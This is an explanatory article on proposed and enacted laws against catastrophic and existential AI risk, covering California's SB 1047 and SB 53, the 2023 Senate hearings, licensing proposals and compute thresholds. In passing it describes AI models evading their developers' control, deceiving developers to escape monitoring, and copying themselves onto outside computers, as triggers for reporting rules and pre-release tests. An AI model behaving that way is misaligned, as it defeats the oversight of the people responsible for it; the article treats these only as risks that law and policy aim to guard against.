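# Legislative proposals for existential AI risk, and why few have become law

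## What the proposals ask for and how they become law

Laws against existential AI risk are meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing mass death or escaping human control. Researchers, AI companies, campaigners and legislators have proposed them since at least 2016, ranging from a duty to publish a safety plan to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems. Few of the proposals have become law. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted binding rules for developers of frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time), but the US Congress had not. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal frontier bills on 4 December, none of which had become law.

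### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (reproduced in Carvão, Adler and colleagues, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). Bills seldom use extinction as a legal test and instead use a narrower category, catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, whose wording is typical, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level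 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer the smaller category. Nobody could bring a case after an extinction, so a preventive law has to base its duties on something officials can recognise earlier, such as deaths or financial losses that a court can count. The smaller category also lets a legislator who finds extinction far-fetched vote for a bill about bioweapons and hacking. The two categories overlap in the third route, loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer cannot direct or stop.

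The phrase "single incident" leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as people gradually handing decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. A law written this way also treats an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills everyone. Campaigners tend to distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. In a September 2026 letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", where "plausibly" marks the existential risks as less certain. European law uses a still broader term, "systemic risk", which according to the European Commission includes both loss of control and risks to fundamental rights.

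### The legal tools, from mildest to strictest

Disclosure rules are the least demanding proposals. A developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for and manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. California requires this of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and also requires a report with each new frontier model. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The government sets no safety standard of its own here, so a company that promises little has few obligations to meet, although a materially false statement about its risks is itself a violation.

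Incident reporting rules also require the developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the attorney general can again seek penalties for failing to report. The EU's code of practice for large models allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and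 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under both of these tools, the developer assesses itself. In an independent evaluation, an outside body may test the model or check whether the company has followed its published plan. Checking compliance is easier but tells the public less about the model. Illinois chose this approach in its 2026 law, the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

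Liability works through the courts after the harm has occurred. It need not prescribe any particular precaution, because the prospect of paying damages if their models injure someone is supposed to make developers careful. Ordinary negligence law already lets an injured person sue, but they usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft House bill of October 2026 that would make suing easier. Liability is a weak defence against the largest risks because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and there would be no claimants after a true existential catastrophe.

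Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before it trains or releases a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would keep an advanced system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes. Developers who did not comply would face federal fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Licensing also raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Carvão and colleagues trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued that a few firms with a great deal at stake will work harder to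 influence rules than a public whose interest is divided among many people. Licensing gives established firms a reason to make that effort, since it can keep newcomers out.

Where the government has blocking authority, a company can sell a model without prior approval, but officials can stop, restrict or reverse its release. A House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The sponsors of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, want civil penalties and what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Whether blocking authority is stricter than licensing depends on the model. Officials would never use it on most models,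 but a model they did block could disappear from the market after customers had come to rely on it.

A ban prohibits development outright instead of setting conditions that developers must meet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American law could not by itself bind a laboratory in another country, so proposals for bans often come with proposals for treaties.

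Real bills mix these tools. The SAFE AI Act alone combines safety frameworks, incident reports, government testing, liability and blocking authority.

### Compute thresholds

Most of these duties apply only to frontier models, and "among the most capable" is too vague for a statute. Legislators therefore use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a stand-in for its capability, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The legal threshold is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training (FLOP/s is a measure of speed). California's law applies above 10^26 FLOP. The EU places its heaviest duties on models at 10^25, a tenth of that.

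For a typical large language model the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, gives this estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

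Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's 10^25 threshold but below California's 10^26 threshold, so the developer would have the EU's heaviest duties and none of California's frontier duties. To reach California's threshold with a model of that size, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

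The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. At the figures it uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half achieved), 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers may use either method as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent. In the worked case, even a 30 percent error would leave the model between the two thresholds.

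Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain a good deal of ability while its official total stays low. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but would overstate the total if applied to the full size of a sparser model.

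Outsiders cannot easily check which developers pass a compute threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, from two companies, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The company counts may differ partly because the law also covers developers that have started a training run and intend to pass the threshold. But the difference also suggests how much a compute threshold's reach depends on figures that only the developers have. European officials can work around this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

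### The path of a US bill

A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and doing so doesn't commit anyone else to support it. The text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill on frontier AI from July 2026, has blanks for its number and committee. Once a bill is introduced, the chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee. LegisLetter lists the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

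If the committee approves the bill, the full House and the full Senate must still pass identical text. The Senate is usually harder, because its rules let a minority prolong debate indefinitely. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 opponents can stop a bill that the majority supports. Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement, but Senate rules exclude from them provisions that are not mainly about money. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so any federal AI bill of 2026 that has not passed by early January 2027 has to start again.

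State legislatures can move faster. In California, an ordinary bill needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

Congress can, however, preempt state laws, either by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or by forbidding states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal "floor" lets states add stricter rules, while a "ceiling" does not. California's statute does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), when Congress has preempted state laws on new technology, it has mainly wanted to keep a national industry from facing conflicting rules, restrain outlier states, or draw on federal expertise, and it does not typically do so without a federal replacement. The 2025 proposal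 for a moratorium on state AI laws, by contrast, would have replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the judgement of the legal research group LawAI. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft, proposed broad preemption in exchange for federal oversight of frontier developers. Much of the bargaining in Congress has been over the terms of that exchange.

### Measuring uptake

Uptake means how far a proposal has gone through four steps: a legislator introduces it as a bill, a committee passes it, the legislature and the executive enact it, and an authority enforces it. In early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, so it had not reached the first step. Passing a committee is a weak sign of success. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

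Enforcement can begin long after a law is enacted. The EU's duties for large models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later.

Legislators can also move a bill closer to enactment by removing its stricter parts. According to CSIS, they added mandatory outside evaluation to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's bill lost a similar duty before it was signed. Counting enacted bills therefore overstates how much of the original proposals became law, and tracking each policy tool separately is more accurate. By December 2026, three states had enacted mandatory disclosure and one had enacted compulsory yearly audits, but no state had enacted a licence for frontier models.

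## Calls for a licensing agency, 2016 to 2023

The lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an early plan for an American AI regulator in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Almost no law then dealt specifically with AI, apart from a few states' rules on self-driving cars and drones, and Scherer doubted that the usual methods of regulation would suit AI. A team could build an AI system with little physical infrastructure, in several countries, from parts whose designers had never coordinated. Outsiders might not be able to detect a dangerous feature. He also feared that an agency with the power to ban products would stifle innovation, so his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would have left unapproved AI legal but made its developers easier to sue.

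Under the Act, a developer seeking certification would first test its system in a closed environment. The agency's rules might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots, or on machines above a certain computing power. The developer would then give the agency the system's complete source code and the test results, and the agency's staff would run their own tests. They would judge the system against published standards, which might cover its risk of causing physical harm, how well its goals matched human interests, and how people could keep control of it. They could certify a system for only some uses.

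Certification would affect a company's liability if its system injured someone. The victim of a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent. The makers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, which means the victim would only have to show that the system caused the harm, however careful the company had been. The victim could also collect the whole sum from any company in the chain, from designer to operator, and that company would then have to recover shares from the others. A distributor would therefore have its own reason to ask about certification. If all the companies behind a certified system had gone bankrupt, the agency would pay successful claimants from a fund.

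Scherer's scheme, like any that relies on lawsuits, would be weakest against the largest disasters. He conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, it might need compulsory approval, as new drugs do. He proposed the scheme to start a conversation, and Congress never enacted it. When senators took up the question seven years later, two of their three witnesses wanted compulsory approval.

### The 2023 hearings

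On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would set tests that a model had to pass before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the developer's compliance.

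Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what threshold should determine which models need a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used in training, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted a licensing agency for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, rather than for the models of 2023, and said such AI might take a long time to arrive.

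Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted something closer to drug regulation, in which developers would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. The agency he proposed would also monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed with both men. In her opening statement, in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), she urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that rules about uses would be hard to apply because the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, but she conceded that some tools might "potentially" require a licence and later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a specialised agency.

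Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman's call a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. A one-sentence statement on extinction, released on 30 May, put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented it as the work of a "historic coalition". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the more than 350 signers included Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

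In June 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made more specific proposals in response to a request for ideas on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The agency received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023). Anthropic's summary of its response, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, proposed a confidential government registry in which developers would enter large training runs before starting them, with details of the model, the computing infrastructure and their safety plans. Officials would also set a risk threshold. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted outside experts to attack every advanced model in search of weaknesses before its release, but thought the government should first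 help build up a supply of such experts, since almost all worked for AI companies.

On 25 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further before Blumenthal's subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he asked for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. This would have worked much like a licence, though Amodei did not call it one. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

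Amodei based his case mainly on biological risks. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years. He described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest, so the public could do little to check his forecast. He called existential risk "at least potentially real", but thought it too abstract and distant to legislate on directly. He thought lawmakers would do better to practise on nearer dangers.

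### Two blueprints

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing that summer. It had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though their authorship did not commit their employers to its views. The paper started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread fast. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

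"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed three building blocks. The first was a process in which AI researchers, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write safety standards and keep them up to date. At a minimum, developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and controllability, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and repeat the assessment if important new information emerged. These standards could begin as voluntary and later become law.

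Registration and reporting came next, because officials cannot regulate work they don't know about. Governments could audit companies, require them to disclose how they built and tested their models, and protect employees who reported dangers.

The third building block was a means of making developers comply. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could fine companies or bar them from the market, but only after they had broken a rule, whereas companies would need a licence before they released a model. Anderljung and colleagues compared this licence to the approval a drug needs before sale. They suggested that a licence to develop a model might be necessary too, since a model could be stolen or used internally before release. American law has precedents for controls at this stage. Experimental aircraft need a special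 certificate before testing, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They thought that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but that governments could start on standards and reporting immediately.

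In early September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a framework. Georgetown University's CSET lists its five parts as a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes the framework as requiring companies to have a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the framework would have covered the generation of models that Altman had said did not need a licence.

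The framework would have let the oversight body audit companies that applied for licences and let people harmed by AI sue, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. It would also have made clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. The senators also wanted export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from adversary nations, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023).

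The right to sue had been Hawley's preferred remedy in May, when he told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee and asked why Congress should not simply let anyone harmed by AI go to court. The framework gave each senator something he wanted, which may explain how a Democrat and a Republican could agree on it, but it stated principles and had no statutory text. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The framework was still not law a year later, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which is based on a copy collected in September 2024. The two senators did not propose their compulsory testing bill until 2025.

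### Objections and replies

Much of the argument in 2023 was about whether licensing could work, and supporters of licensing raised several of the objections. Some critics doubted the danger itself, and others wanted a worldwide halt.

One objection was that licensing would keep out new firms. Large companies can afford tests, audits and lawyers more easily than small ones, and Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules would shut out "the little players" without improving safety. Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with a threshold to spare smaller developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to limit small organisations' costs. A threshold protects a start-up with a modest model, but a start-up that hopes to overtake OpenAI would still have to meet the full cost of a licence before it could sell its best product.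 Altman told Booker that having only a few leading developers carried dangers but also left fewer companies to watch closely.

Open models raised a harder problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them and no agency can recall the copies. But open release also lowers costs and lets academics study large models that they could not afford to build. Altman said he did not want to stop the open-source community and would again rely on a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good, but thought developers might have to withhold the most dangerous models until they could show that release was safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. For the most capable models, this largely concedes the objection that licensing would restrict open release.

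The agency would also have had no agreed tests to use. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. Anderljung and colleagues found no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. Both recommended funding better measurement, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods. Their response is reasonable, but it weakens the case for immediate licensing, because an agency without reliable tests would have to approve or refuse models on weak evidence.

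Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, worried more about staff. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them". Another fear was that regulation would slow American firms while China pressed ahead. Altman himself listed this among the perils of an agency. Amodei proposed securing the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on company servers, so that the United States could keep its lead while holding its own companies to strict standards.

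### From the Insight Forums to the Biden order

Senate leaders did not take up the framework as a bill. On 12 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from Microsoft's Smith and Nvidia's chief scientist, as Miller (2023) notes in *Transcript*. The next day, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted the first of his AI Insight Forums. By December, Schumer and three colleagues from both parties had held nine of these closed-door meetings with executives, researchers and campaigners. In a roadmap published in May 2024, they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research. They also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, but the roadmap contained no licensing bill.

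President Biden had meanwhile acted without Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put every model then on the market below 10^26, so the general threshold was aimed at the next generation.

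The order required much of the reporting that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted, and it directed NIST to start on testing guidelines. Developers had to inform the government but did not need a licence or have to wait for its approval. The reporting rule had no new statute behind it, so the next president could cancel it without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, California legislators had used the 10^26 threshold in a bill.

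## California's SB 1047 and the researchers' model bills, 2024

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It came closer to becoming law than any earlier American bill on catastrophic AI risk. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in August by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

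### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

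The cost test would have mattered more as chips became cheaper. By the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost $100 million at $1.78 an hour. At a lower hourly price, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold and still fallen outside the law. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

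The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill set no number for "mass casualties".

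Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it against theft and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down. They would have had to publish the protocol, except for trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under their control. Copies that other people had downloaded were exempt, because open-source programmers had feared that the law would force a kill switch into every model. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

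Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The strictest clause would have banned release, and most internal use, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement for the attorney general, and the company would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

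The bill would have protected employees who went to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to think that the company was breaking the law. It would also have protected them if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm that no law forbade, even from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid advisers would have had the same protection.

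The attorney general would have enforced the bill in court, though an employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could also have asked a judge for a temporary order. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just passed the cost test, those fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Fines applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought uncapped damages and a court order to make a company comply.

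The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". That is true of the final text, which let developers assess their own models and release them without anyone's approval. It is less clearly true of the June version, which from 2028 would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. This comes close to a licence, with private firms doing the checking.

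### The amendments and Anthropic's two letters

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June changes narrowed the bill to very large models and clarified who was liable for modified copies. The largest changes came on 15 August, after a campaign by AI companies and investors.

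Anthropic (2024) had set out its terms in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company agreed that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties for an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. It warned that officials might be mistaken about which precautions worked. Its own leaders, it said, had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

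Anthropic's alternative would have required a developer to publish a protocol but let it choose the contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to publish or follow the protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a terrorist had used the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse such requests, while a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack.

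This plan makes good use of what companies know about their own systems. But like Matthew Scherer's 2016 scheme, it relies on the threat of lawsuits, which is weakest against the largest disasters. Anthropic's exception for imminent risks would help only if officials learned of the danger in time.

Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and let developers choose specific tests after training instead of before it. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

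| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Weigh the quality of a protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Granted |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Granted |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Partly granted: fines needed harm or an imminent threat, but court orders could enforce the whole bill |
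| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees | Mostly refused |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. It said the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and it never directly asked him to sign. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Calvin answered that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic thought the subject might suit the federal government better, but it accepted a state law because it doubted that Congress would act in time.

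When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, in September 2025, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That phrase describes the version Anthropic opposed in July 2024 better than the one that reached Newsom. In its August 2024 letter, the company had praised the bill for letting each developer decide the details of its protocol.

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had made the bill milder.

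Calvin's organisation sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice, meaning that the three groups promoted it and worked on it with Wiener. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three senators as coauthors and names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as supporters. Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth".

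The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI also opposed it. Members of Congress from Wiener's own party told the Assembly's speaker in a letter on 19 August that the amendments had left "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

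In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing, but he objected to the design of SB 1047.

Newsom argued that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He was right about the bill's coverage. Apart from its whistleblower clause, it applied only to models that cost at least $100 million, and no agency could lower that figure. It would not have covered a small model built to design viruses. But a broader law would have put more burdens on small companies, and Newsom also worried about harming innovation. President Biden's 2023 order had offered a way to fix the gap by setting a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly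 on biological data.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did apply to the whole model, however customers used it. But new uses did not add duties, and the standard was always an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which drafting emails would not create. The setting also matters less for the harms in the bill than for those from biased hiring software, because a model that can help make a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window.

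His last argument was that regulation must keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about where AI systems are heading. The bill's text largely contradicts him on keeping pace. Each year, the state would have updated the compute threshold and its guidance, and developers would have reviewed their protocols. The guidance would also have had to agree with that of federal testing bodies. His argument about evidence was stronger, because legislators were acting on a forecast. The Assembly committee itself described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

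The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This omits the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, which companies had most reason to fear. Newsom began his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was also considering the state's economy. The legislature did not attempt an override, which would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

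A month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* argued that governments had eighteen months to act. The post cited AI models' rapid improvement at programming. In October 2023 the company's best model could solve about 2 percent of a set of real software problems, and a year later its successor solved 49 percent. Anthropic judged that models still gave would-be weapon makers only slightly more help than existing software and the internet, but thought the gap was growing fast.

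Anthropic wanted any law to be simple and narrow, to make companies publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them, and to give companies an incentive to make the policies effective. It had argued for liability in the July letter, but in the post it left the choice of incentive open. Regulators might, for example, specify which dangers a policy had to address. Anthropic also responded to the case for regulating uses, which Newsom preferred. Like Senator Hirono in 2023, it thought such rules would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, and it added that the underlying model is easier to track because building one takes so much money and hardware. It acknowledged that rules about uses might make more sense for products that other businesses build on its models.

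On SB 1047, Anthropic was "positive about it overall" but said the bill had not won over enough of the interested parties. The company still preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop. Eighteen months later, at the end of April 2026, Congress had not passed such a law.

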